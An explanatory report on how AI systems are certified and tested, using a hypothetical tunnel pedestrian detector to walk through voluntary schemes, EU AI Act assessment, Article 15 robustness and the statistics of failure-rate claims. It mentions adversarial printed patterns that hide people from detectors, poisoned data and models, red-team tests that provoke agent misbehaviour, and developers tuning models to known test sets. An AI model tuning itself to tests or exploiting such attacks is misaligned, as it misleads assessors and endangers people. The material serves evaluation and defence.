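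The test criteria of MISSION KI, a voluntary German quality standard, draw mainly on the Fraunhofer catalogue, the AIC4 catalogue for cloud services and a specification called VDE SPEC 90012, according to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Assessors always examine reliability, but they may skip some of the other values if they don't apply. In *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026), the German technical association VDE offers to evaluate products against the standard. The service is for low-risk systems, and a tunnel detector can hardly be considered low-risk.

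### Two trials on a real system

Three researchers in Graz have tried the Fraunhofer catalogue twice on software that recognises emotions in faces. The software was part of RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression.

In the first trial, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, worked from public documents about the original program, EmoPy. Its developers had moved on, so nobody could fill gaps or fix faults, and the researchers had to assume which model the installation used. They examined two of the six dimensions, reliability and fairness. They judged the system certifiable on reliability if someone improved its testing and documentation, but not on fairness without major work, because the documents contained no proper analysis of bias and no measure of fairness.

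This result showed only that evidence was missing. The researchers had no measurements by group, so they could not tell whether the model treated anyone unfairly. They also found that the catalogue deals only with documentation and never directly with code, repeats some questions, and gives little guidance on how to answer its questions. They wanted more technical guidance from TÜV AUSTRIA's catalogue, but could not use it for a trial because it was not fully public.

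For the second trial, the team rebuilt the model so that they could test and change it. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the rebuilt model chose the correct emotion out of four about 54% of the time, but its average confidence was only 27%, barely above the 25% expected from random guessing. The low confidence may be partly an artefact of the training method, which rewarded the proportions between the model's four outputs and not their absolute size, but the problem was absent from the earlier documents and the team found it only by testing.

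The team then enlarged the model, added images and labelled them by gender, race and age group. Accuracy rose to 68.2%, above the minimum of 60%, and confidence rose to 78.7%. The team concluded that the system met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness.

There are several reasons to be careful with that verdict:

- **Unlike tests.** The team measured the old and new models on different mixes of images, so the 14-point gain is not a like-for-like comparison.
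- **Confidence above accuracy.** If 78.7% is the average over all test images, the new model is too sure of itself by about ten points. The assessment counted the higher confidence purely as an improvement.
- **Weak spots below the minimum.** Accuracy was 45.6% for people aged 70 and over and 54.9% on blurred images. The team accepted this because older people were not the installation's main audience and its operators can prevent blur.
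- **Simulated conditions.** The team imitated headscarves and caps by covering parts of the face with drawn shapes, which is close to the filter shortcut that TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors criticise.

The weak spots matter most for the tunnel. An art installation can tolerate them, but a tunnel detector could pass on its average in the same way and still fail in smoke, which the operator can't keep out. The trial shows that a provider can use the catalogue to find and repair faults during development. It can't show that an independent assessor would have passed the system, because the team assessed its own work and covered only two of the six dimensions.

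### certAInty

Switzerland's certAInty scheme puts more weight on technical tests. Researchers at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) developed it with the certification company CertX. The project ended in December 2024, according to ZHAW's *certAInty*.

*AI Assessment in Practice*, by Forster, Schilling and colleagues, analyses 38 standards, laws and guidance documents and turns them into 139 objectives. Each objective has one or more "means of compliance", which are the things an applicant must do or document, and there are 260 of these in all. One objective is that the applicant should define how to measure performance. To meet it, the applicant chooses suitable measures, justifies the choice, and states the expected results on the training, validation and test data. The applicant therefore proposes the pass mark here too.

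The researchers also identified 95 techniques for measuring properties such as robustness and explainability, many of them from existing toolboxes. Forster and colleagues warn that the toolboxes were developed largely apart from regulation, so it isn't entirely clear how well they suit compliance work.

For reliability, the scheme divides possible inputs into three kinds. In the invented tunnel, an ordinary case could be an image with slight headlight glare, and the detector should perform well on it. Smoke would be a robustness case, a larger disturbance under which the detector should still perform well. Images from a camera that has come loose and films the ceiling would be out of domain, and the system should detect the error instead of reporting an empty road.

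The software can run the tests automatically. Whenever someone changes the model's code or the data, it retrains the model, repeats the evaluation and stores the results. Developers can use it to track compliance, and certifiers can use it to test a client's model themselves. The team tried the methods on images of skin lesions and on a system that detects vehicles on construction sites. In the vehicle tests they varied the weather and image distortions, which is about as close to the tunnel problem as any published trial described here. *certAInty*, by Denzel, Forster and colleagues, adds autonomous driving as a third case.

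certAInty's coverage is uneven, with 105 means of compliance for reliability, 17 for cybersecurity and six for safety. Forster and colleagues put fairness and data privacy among the next steps, whereas Denzel and colleagues already list fairness as part of the scheme. Language models are harder to assess because their answers depend on context and are sometimes unpredictable. Forster and colleagues expect to need new requirements and methods for them, so the tunnel's assistant would be the weakest part of any certAInty assessment.

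According to ZHAW, CertX bases its services on the framework. The testing group SGS bought CertX in December 2024 (SGS, 2026), and SGS also certifies AI management systems. A buyer who receives an SGS certificate for "AI" should check whether it covers the AI system itself or the management system.

| | TRUSTED AI | Fraunhofer catalogue | certAInty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Certificate | Assessment without a certificate | Certificate, under a scheme that CertX uses |
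| Object | Trained model in a defined application | One AI application and its surroundings | AI system from concept to operation |
| Access | Documents, interviews, test records | Documents | Documents, and the model if the certifier tests it |
| Tests | Developer's tests on unseen data; field test from level 2 | None that the assessor must run | Selected technical methods, partly automated |
| Pass mark | Set for each application; auditors check that it is reasonable | Derived for each application | Proposed and justified by the applicant |
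| Published criteria | Requirements on request; auditors' notes confidential | All | Examples and totals |
| Validity | Three years with yearly audits (2021 rules) | Not applicable | Tests can run again after each change |

None of the three includes a fixed limit for missed detections, so the road authority would do best to write its own limit into the contract before the supplier picks a scheme.

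### Processes, agents and official routes

France's national testing laboratory, LNE, certifies the processes by which a company designs, develops, evaluates and maintains AI. The authority would learn more about how the detector was made from an LNE certificate than from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but the LNE certificate still covers only a process.

IEEE, the international engineering association, certifies the ethics of AI systems through its CertifAIEd programme. According to Forster and colleagues, the programme covers transparency, accountability, bias and privacy. ZHAW hosted the first Swiss training course for its assessors, which lasted three days. An assessor could approve how the tunnel operator handles images of drivers without measuring how many detections the system misses.

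AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. A young American company, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched it in 2025 and links its certification to insurance. The standard combines a review of the provider's safeguards with tests designed to make the agent misbehave. The tunnel's assistant only answers questions, but the standard would become relevant if the supplier let it close lanes.

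The British Standards Institution (not Germany's BSI, which has the same initials) lists an AIUC service for agents on its website. On the same page, it offers independent checks of a provider's claims about performance, bias and robustness, with a separate version for adapted language models. It calls these checks "assessment" and uses "get certified" only for other services. For the tunnel detector, such an assessment might be more useful than many certificates, provided the authority can read the report.

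In 2022, Singapore released AI Verify, a testing framework with software that companies can run on their own models. The tests produce a report, not a pass or fail result. In South Korea, by contrast, the Telecommunications Technology Association began certifying the trustworthiness of AI products in 2023. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for government support for voluntary certification.

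China relies mainly on registration. Since 2022, providers of certain public-facing algorithms have had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration. Public generative services that can influence opinion must also pass a security assessment, which largely covers the content they produce. A filing number for the tunnel's assistant would not be evidence that the detector works in smoke.

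## Legal conformity assessment in the European Union

Companies apply for the certificates described so far because customers ask for them. The EU's AI Act will soon make an assessment compulsory for "high-risk" AI systems. The provider, roughly the company that sells the system under its own name, must show that the system meets legal requirements before putting it on the market. In most cases the provider does the assessment itself, so the buyer of the hypothetical tunnel system will get the provider's declaration instead of a certificate.

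The Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems and rewrote some of them. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, is a copy of the Act with the changes marked.

### Classifying the tunnel system

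An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. Annex I lists EU product laws, for example on lifts and medical devices. If a product under one of these laws needs a third-party assessment, an AI safety component in it is high-risk. Annex III lists uses, such as scoring exams and sorting job applications. One entry covers safety components used in managing and operating road traffic, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page also gives transport as an example of critical infrastructure.

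Under the 2026 definition, a safety component is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or endangers them if it fails. The tunnel detector fits both descriptions. The amended Act excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of efficiency, convenience or user assistance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The detector would not be excluded even if its supplier presented it as a tool for keeping traffic moving, because a person it misses may be run over.

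The definition refers to a component "of a product or of an AI system", and a lawyer could still object that a road tunnel is neither. On that reading, however, the entry for road traffic would cover very little.

The language-model assistant is a harder case. It assists users, but they ask it about emergency procedures, and a wrong answer about closing the tunnel could lead to deaths. The supplier would be unwise to assume it is exempt.

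A provider can also argue that a system with a listed use poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must then document this assessment, register the system and show the assessment to the authorities on request. This exception is unlikely to apply to a detector that determines which camera image an operator looks at first.

The cameras probably don't change the classification. If they transmit by radio, EU radio law applies to them, but under the 2026 amendment a product doesn't count toward the classification if it needs third-party assessment only because of risks that don't affect health and safety, such as radio interference.

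### From technical file to CE marking

Once the supplier has classified the system as high-risk, it has to take six steps:

1. **Technical file.** It documents the system's purpose, design, training data, test results, known limits and risk management. Small and mid-sized companies may use a simplified form.
2. **Quality management system.** Under Article 17 it sets up procedures for design, testing, data management, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.
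3. **Conformity assessment.** It follows the route that Article 43 prescribes for this kind of system.
4. **Declaration.** It signs an EU declaration of conformity and so takes legal responsibility for the system. It keeps the declaration and the file for ten years.
5. **CE marking.** It puts the CE mark on the system or its documents. If a notified body (an officially designated independent assessor) took part in the assessment, that body's number follows the mark.
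6. **Registration.** Providers enter most Annex III systems in an EU database, but they register those for critical infrastructure at national level. The road authority should therefore not expect to find the detector in the EU database.

The technical file can be difficult for a full-stack supplier to compile because it may have bought the assistant's language model or the inference framework from other companies. Article 25 requires the provider and those companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs. This duty does not cover components offered publicly under a free and open-source licence, other than general-purpose AI models. A supplier that uses a free and open-source inference framework may therefore have to find out for itself how the framework behaves.

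### Internal control and notified bodies

Article 43 provides for two main procedures. In one, internal control, the provider carries out the assessment without any outside party. It checks its quality management system against Article 17 and its technical file against the Act's requirements, and verifies that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system match the file.

In the other procedure, a notified body audits the quality management system and examines the technical file. It can demand more tests or run them itself, and it gets access to the training, validation and test data. If that isn't enough, it can ask for access to the trained model. It issues a certificate if it finds that the system complies, then carries out periodic audits. The certificate lasts at most four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I systems.

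| Kind of high-risk system | Example | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems (Annex III, point 1) | Remote identification, emotion recognition | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications and chooses internal control |
| Other listed uses (Annex III, points 2 to 8) | Safety components for road traffic, exam scoring | The provider |
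| Systems in regulated products (Annex I, Section A) | Medical devices, lifts | Whoever the product law prescribes, with the AI Act's requirements added |
| Systems in products with their own regime (Annex I, Section B) | Cars, aircraft and, since the 2026 amendment, machinery | Whoever the product law prescribes, with AI requirements to be written into that law |

The tunnel detector belongs in the second row, so its supplier may assess it, and Article 43 offers no other route. This is consistent with the list of codes that the European Union added in 2026, which national authorities use to state which kinds of system a notified body may assess. The only Annex III systems on the list are biometric. The list has a code for technology that processes images and video, but it is meant to be combined with a code for a product or a biometric use. The road authority could still hire a notified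 body to examine the detector under a private contract, but the result would not be an AI Act certificate.

Without a harmonised standard or common specification to follow, a supplier of face recognition must bring in a notified body, but a tunnel supplier decides for itself how robust its detector has to be, even though a failure could kill someone. The emotion-recognition software that the researchers in Graz assessed themselves would fall under the stricter rule if an installation used it commercially.

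The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, describe the limit on third-party assessment as suitable "at least in an initial phase", because existing certifiers mostly know product safety and the risks involved are of different kinds. This reasoning has some merit, since an assessor without experience of image detectors might add cost but little knowledge. Market surveillance authorities can also demand the technical file for a self-assessed system and order the provider to correct or withdraw it. Breaches of a provider's duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. But authorities mostly use these powers after the system is on the market, and perhaps only after an accident.

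For regulated products, existing notified bodies may assess AI systems if earlier checks have established their competence in certain respects. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Some product laws let manufacturers skip third-party assessment if they follow harmonised standards. A manufacturer with a high-risk AI system can use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's technical requirements. The harmonised standards for those requirements are not yet available.

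### What Article 15 demands

Article 15 of the Act comes closest to addressing the road authority's question about smoke, updates and attacks. It requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity" and consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle, but sets no minimum figures. The provider must state the accuracy figures, and how it measured them, in the instructions for use.

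*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares the article with research on machine learning. One difficulty is that researchers use "robustness" for both accidental and deliberate disturbances, whereas the Act uses "robustness" for accidental causes and "cybersecurity" for deliberate ones. Under the Act, smoke in the tunnel is a robustness problem, while a printed pattern that hides a pedestrian from the detector is a cybersecurity problem. A supplier that reports excellent "robustness" should therefore explain which kind of disturbance it tested.

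The first paragraph of Article 15 requires an appropriate level of robustness, but the fourth requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults. Nolte and colleagues read the stricter phrase as explaining what "appropriate" means. Taken literally, this would be very demanding, because the supplier could always add another row of thermal cameras. However, they point out that other articles take the state of the art into account, allow requirements to be balanced against each other and accept some remaining risk. Two competent assessors could still disagree about whether a system needs more cameras.

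For cybersecurity, the Act requires only that systems be "resilient". Nolte and colleagues consider this a slightly lower standard, and think the reason may be that a provider has more control over its own errors than over attackers.

Researchers often measure a model's robustness by how little its accuracy drops when it is tested on disturbed data instead of normal data. But the Act lets the provider choose the accuracy measure, and a model can look more robust under one measure than under another.

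Suppose the invented supplier tests its detector on 10,000 images, of which 200 show a person. It misses 10 people in clear air and 80 in smoke, and never raises a false alarm. Its accuracy, measured as the share of images it judges correctly, falls only from 99.9% to 99.2%. That drop would not alarm the road authority, but the drop in the share of people it finds, from 95% to 60%, would.

**What "consistent" means.** The Act defines neither "consistent" nor "lifecycle". Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance in a performance measure over time could indicate consistency, where variance is the average squared distance of the monthly results from their mean. Variance is only useful together with a minimum performance, because a detector that finds exactly 60% of people in smoke every month has zero variance, while one that improves from 60% to 95% has a high variance. How much variation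 to tolerate depends on the use, and Nolte and colleagues want standards or official guidelines to settle it.

Article 15 applies to the whole system, but most technical research on robustness covers only the model. Nolte and colleagues conclude that a provider should assess each component and then combine the results. Assessing the whole system can help a supplier, because the Act accepts backup solutions as a way to achieve robustness. For example, a mediocre detector backed by a separate smoke alarm might be safer than a better detector alone.

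If a system continues to learn in service, its developers must also deal with feedback loops, in which the system's outputs influence its later inputs. For example, a tunnel detector that learned only from alarms that operators confirmed would never learn from the people it missed. Article 15 covers this problem only for systems that continue to learn, but Nolte and colleagues argue that a model with fixed weights may also need protection, because feedback can reduce its accuracy.

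**Weaknesses specific to AI.** The article lists attacks that providers must address where appropriate, including manipulated training data, manipulated models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. It also lists "model flaws", a term Nolte and colleagues consider vague. They propose imagining the same system with a rule-based program in place of the model, and they would count a weakness as specific to AI if it would then disappear. By this test, a pattern that exploits what the detector learned targets a weakness specific to AI, but a stolen maintenance password does not, because it would work just as well against the rule-based system.

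### The new dates and the late standards

Most rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a use listed in Annex III, including the tunnel detector, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because of a product law in Annex I. Under the original timetable, most of the rules would have applied from 2 August 2026.

A supplier that sells its first unit before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the road authority buys the detector in early 2027, it should require the supplier to make the detector compliant by that deadline. Otherwise, the authority may have to pay for the work separately.

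The main reason for the delay was that standards and national authorities weren't ready. A provider that follows a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities presume it has met the legal requirements the standard covers. The presumption applies only once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's deadline of 30 April 2025 for delivering the standards. In October they announced exceptional measures to speed up the work. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a new drafting group would help with the drafts, and a standard could skip the formal vote if the public enquiry went well. The committee would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version, so a standard might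 be published with a serious gap that a reviewer had already found.

At a committee meeting that November, the Commission was still urging delivery of the "long-overdue standards", according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), reported that the Commission had also proposed to make the start of the high-risk rules depend on whether standards and other support were available. The final regulation sets fixed dates instead, so the rules will apply even if the remaining standards are late again.

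### EN 18286

By December 2026 only one harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, was in place. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October.

EN 18286:2026 specifies a quality management system for providers in any sector. If the tunnel supplier follows it, the authorities will presume that its procedures satisfy Article 17 to the extent that the standard covers that article. The supplier could support a claim under Article 17 with written procedures that require a smoke test before every release, set out who reviews the results, and explain how to report a serious incident. Those procedures would not create a presumption that the detector performs well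 enough in smoke, because that falls under Article 15.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not have the same legal effect. The British standards body BSI (2026) compared ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001 with Article 17 and found that neither covers a strategy for legal compliance, the reporting of serious incidents or communication with authorities. BSI presents EN 18286 as an addition to ISO/IEC 42001, not a replacement. A supplier with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may be able to reuse many of its records but would need to fill these gaps.

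The standards that would help with the detector itself are still drafts. They include one on accuracy and robustness, one on risk management, and one on cybersecurity (prEN 18282). Until the Commission cites them, a supplier can use the drafts as guidance, but following them gives no presumption of conformity. The supplier has to explain in its technical file why the chosen tests and limits are appropriate, and the road authority should ask to see that explanation.

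### Cybersecurity documents that count towards Article 15

The supplier can meet part of Article 15 with documents issued under other EU laws. Under Article 42, a system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but only those the certificate covers. The EUCC certificate for the security chip could support the claim that outsiders cannot easily copy the encryption keys. It would not cover the printed pattern, because the laboratory never examined the detector.

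Nolte and colleagues also point out that the two laws draw the boundaries of cybersecurity differently. The EU's Cybersecurity Act, on which the schemes are based, includes both accidental and deliberate threats, whereas Article 15 treats accidental ones under robustness. A certificate might therefore include tests of accidental failures, but Article 42 would still give a presumption of conformity only for cybersecurity.

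The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law that sets security requirements for products with digital elements, including hardware and software, offers another way to show compliance. If a high-risk AI system within its scope meets those requirements, the law treats the system as complying with the cybersecurity part of Article 15, to the extent that the system's EU declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act covers that part. Regulation 2026/1744 added this rule to Article 42 of the AI Act. The new paragraph doesn't state the limit concerning the declaration itself, but it refers to the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, and according to a recital, the relationship between the two laws should not change.

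The hypothetical supplier could thus save work by using one set of evidence for both laws. The authority should check that the evidence also covers attacks on the model. Even a complete declaration would not count towards accuracy or towards robustness in smoke.

### Who should write the technical rules

Since 1985, EU product laws have usually stated essential requirements and left the technical details to standards organisations. The European Commission defended this approach in its reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Legislators would struggle to write test methods for every kind of AI system or revise them as quickly as the technology changes. Experts who build such systems can do this better, and the Commission still decides whether to cite the resulting standards.

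According to the Commission, seven of its officials follow the AI standards committee, JTC 21, as non-voting observers, and the standards organisations must report on their progress every six months. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. After the Commission cites a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

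Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group behind the complaint, is not satisfied with these safeguards. Its *Bias baked in* (2025) argues that large technology companies dominate the work, while independent experts and civil society are outnumbered and short of money. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) gives the group's count for JTC 21: 54 of its 143 members represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%. These figures do not show that companies weakened any particular requirement, and a committee without industry experts might write tests that nobody could carry out. But outsiders cannot easily check for undue influence, because the committee does not publish its minutes or a list of participants.

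In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission called transparency a key principle for standards organisations. Yet when the group later asked for documents showing whom the experts worked for, the Commission said it had none. The complaint's demands are that the Commission publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, and give access to minutes and working documents.

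The legal argument for openness rests partly on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott* (2016) the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in access to finished ones. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman notes that the court has not decided whether the same interest extends to minutes and lists of participants.

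Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration by the Commission. Two days later, however, in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), she called for more openness in how the standards organisations work.

The Commission has a good case for using outside experts, but a weaker one for letting them work in private. It checks whether drafts meet the legal requirements and says that, if they do, it has no power to interfere with their technical content. When the law requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness, many drafts could pass that check. A committee that sets a minimum detection rate, or lets each provider choose one, is also deciding how much risk people in a tunnel must accept. Publishing the minutes would let a road authority see who argued for which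 option, and why.

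## Stating a failure rate and testing for it

No test can refute a supplier's claim that its detector is "robust in smoke", because the claim doesn't specify how thick the smoke may be or how many people the detector may miss. The EU's AI Act doesn't supply these limits, since it requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness. For the invented tunnel, a testable claim could be that, in the listed conditions, the system fails to raise an alarm within ten seconds in at most 1 of 1,000 incidents.

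### What a testable claim needs

The position paper *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* uses "functional trustworthiness" to mean the qualities of a trained model that a statistical test can measure. It sets the same three requirements as the TRUSTED AI scheme: a precisely defined operating domain, a minimum performance, which the paper bases on the risks, and a test on independent random samples.

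The domain must be defined clearly enough that an engineer who had no part in the development can draw random examples from it. In the paper, a description of how to draw a tunnel scene at random is enough, because nobody can write down the probability of every possible scene. The road authority might specify a random camera, a random hour of the year, a type of incident from an agreed list, and a smoke density drawn in the proportions that fire services have recorded.

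The proportions of the test cases matter as much as the list of conditions they cover. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the right figure there is 90.7%. Both testers worked correctly, but nobody had told them what proportions to use. Wiesbrock proposes assigning a probability to each combination of conditions in the domain and drawing test cases according to those probabilities, and shows how to do this for automatic trains.

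Even when the test samples match the real mix of conditions, the overall miss rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 1% of incidents in the tunnel involve smoke. A detector that misses 5% of people in smoke but detects everyone in clear air has an overall miss rate of 0.05%, half of what the claim allows. The authority therefore needs a separate limit for smoke. The position paper allows testers to draw extra samples from critical conditions, as long as they adjust the calculation to account for the extra samples.

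The minimum performance should come from the risk analysis, not from what the model happens to achieve. If the hypothetical tunnel has 200 incidents a year, a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 means one missed incident every five years on average. The authority can then ask whether a patrol or a smoke alarm would catch the missed incident, and whether it can accept the remaining risk.

Finally, the testers must draw their samples at random after training has finished, and no information about them may reach the developers. The position paper therefore rejects fixed test sets for certification. They are useful for comparing research methods, but once a certificate depends on a known set of images, developers will eventually tune their model to it. A certifier would thus need fresh incidents for each new version, which is expensive but, according to the paper, unavoidable for many applications.

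### How many incidents without a miss

Suppose the detector's true miss rate is *p*. It catches one incident with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent incidents in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers want a detector that is worse than claimed to have at most a 5% chance of a clean result, so they need

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and therefore *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

For *p* = 0.001 the formula gives 2,994.2, so the supplier must show 2,995 independent incidents without a miss. The rule of three, 3/*p*, gives a quick approximation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of AI models. A limit of 1 in 100 requires 299 clean trials, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires 29,956. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that a limit of one failure in a billion requires roughly three billion trials.

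The 95% means that a detector with a miss rate above 1 in 1,000 would pass this test less than 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that the detector is good enough.

If the detector misses three of 3,000 incidents, its observed miss rate is 0.1%, but a somewhat worse detector could easily have had the same result. The usual way to allow for this is to calculate the Clopper–Pearson bound, the miss rate at which three or fewer misses would occur only 5% of the time. For three misses in 3,000 incidents, the bound is about 0.26%, so the supplier can claim a miss rate of at most about 1 in 390, which doesn't meet the target of 1 in 1,000.

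The more familiar margin of error, based on the bell curve, gives just under 0.2% for the same data. With no misses, it gives an upper limit of zero, which is absurd. For this reason, *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying learned control policies, describes such approximations as unsafe when the failure rate is near zero.

A good detector can also easily fail a zero-miss test. The table shows how many incidents testers need to support a claimed miss rate of 1 in 1,000 if they allow some misses, and how often two better detectors would pass.

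| Misses allowed | Independent incidents needed | Chance of passing with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 46% | 99% |

A detector that is twice as good as required will probably fail all of these tests. The supplier has to build in a large margin or pay for a longer test.

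The authority and the supplier should fix the number of incidents and permitted misses before testing starts. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the Clopper–Pearson bounds change abruptly as samples accumulate. For the tunnel, the upper limit would fall slightly with every detected incident and jump with every miss, so a supplier free to choose when to stop could stop before the next jump. It could also repeat the whole test. A detector with a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 passes the zero-miss test by luck about once in 20 attempts, and in 14 attempts it is more likely than not to pass at least once. The authority therefore needs to know about every test the supplier ran, including the failed ones.

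At 200 incidents a year, the tunnel would take 15 years to produce 2,995. The supplier would have to stage incidents, use footage from other tunnels or generate some of the images, and then show that the resulting test set still represents this tunnel. If smoke occurs in 1% of incidents, a test of 2,995 would include only about 30 with smoke. Detecting all 30 would support a limit of roughly 10% on the miss rate in smoke.

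### Three thousand frames from thirty videos

Suppose the hypothetical supplier has already tested the detector on 3,000 images of people and missed none. If the images are frames from 30 videos, 100 from each, they provide less evidence than 3,000 unrelated images would. If the detector finds somebody in one frame, it will probably find the same person a fraction of a second later, so the next frame adds little information.

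Statisticians measure this with the intra-cluster correlation ρ, which is 0 if the result on one frame doesn't help predict the results on other frames of the same video, and 1 if all frames of a video give the same result. With *m* frames per video, the design effect is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. For *m* = 100 and ρ = 0.5 it is 50.5, so the supplier's 3,000 images give the same precision as about 3,000 / 50.5 ≈ 59 independent images.

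Kaur warns that the design effect only approximates the spread of the results, and recommends a model that represents the clusters directly, such as the beta-binomial distribution. For these 30 clean videos, that model gives an upper limit of about 1.9%. It would be wrong to put 59 into the zero-miss formula instead, which would give about 5%. The 1.9% limit is still about 19 times the 0.1% that 3,000 independent images would have supported, and it depends on the assumed correlation, which the supplier would have to estimate.

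The unit of counting can also change what a figure means. Kaur cites the published safety results for Claude 2, an older language model from Anthropic. The developers sampled five answers to each of 328 harmful prompts, and for four of the prompts the model gave a response that scored as more harmful than a refusal. This gives a rate per prompt. Users receive individual answers, but the document does not include the number of harmful answers among the 1,640. In the tunnel, the claim concerns incidents, so a report that counts frames doesn't address it, however many frames it covers.

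### A public limit and a sampling test

In the EU, the tunnel supplier would choose its own limit. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a two-stage process in which a public authority, rather than the developer, first sets the acceptable failure rate and the range of disturbances that the system must withstand. The developer then tests the system against those figures, and an outside laboratory can repeat the test without seeing the model's weights. The system passes only if the upper bound on its failure rate is within the limit.

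Levy and Perl compare the authority's decision to setting a speed limit. Engineers can estimate how many accidents a given limit will cause, but they can't calculate how many a society should accept. The proposal would make that decision public, so people who drive through the tunnel could object to it.

For the test, Levy and Perl rely on two existing methods. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, measure how a network reacts to random disturbances of one input:

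1. Take an image and make, say, 1,000 copies with random changes, none larger than a set size.
2. Run the copies through the network, and for each one record the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer.
3. Check whether these confidences follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, rescale them with a standard formula, the Box–Cox transformation, and check again. If they still don't, stop and report a failure.
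4. Calculate from the curve how likely it is that the network will give a wrong answer with more than a chosen confidence, such as 60%. One minus that probability is the image's robustness score.

In one of their examples, the wrong-answer confidences average 0.499 with a standard deviation of about 0.06. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so the score is about 96%.

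RoMA is attractive because it can estimate the rate of rare failures from the tail of the curve, without observing any. Its main risk is that it extrapolates when failure rates are very small, because a thousand samples provide little information about the far end of the tail.

A certificate needs more than one image, so *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) draws many images of one category, runs RoMA on each image that the network classifies correctly, and averages the scores. It then bounds the error with Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average can stray from its true value. In the paper's trial, aeroplanes scored highest at 99.91%, and cats and ships lowest at 99.52%.

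These scores cover only images the network classified correctly, so they don't measure what the tunnel needs, even though the figures look close. The network's ordinary accuracy was 93.7%. A tunnel detector that overlooked one person in ten in clear air could still have an excellent gRoMA score for the other nine. The trial also used 100 images per category and tolerated an error of five percentage points, which is 50 times the miss rate in the tunnel claim. To reduce the error to 0.1 points at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality in its basic form would require about 1.5 million images. Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with an emergency braking system and a limit of one failure in a billion, for which the same formula gives more than a billion billion images. They concede that the inequality is conservative, and they report no measurements from a real braking system.

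### How far RoMA's estimates hold

The best evidence for RoMA is a comparison with Exact Count, an algorithm that divides the whole range of inputs into safe and unsafe regions to compute the true failure rate. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, ran both on small artificial networks. In the six cases where Exact Count finished, RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of the true rate. RoMA took about eight minutes each time, while Exact Count took between three and a half minutes and just over an hour. On networks for aircraft collision avoidance, RoMA took less than 16 minutes, while Exact Count had not finished after 24 hours.

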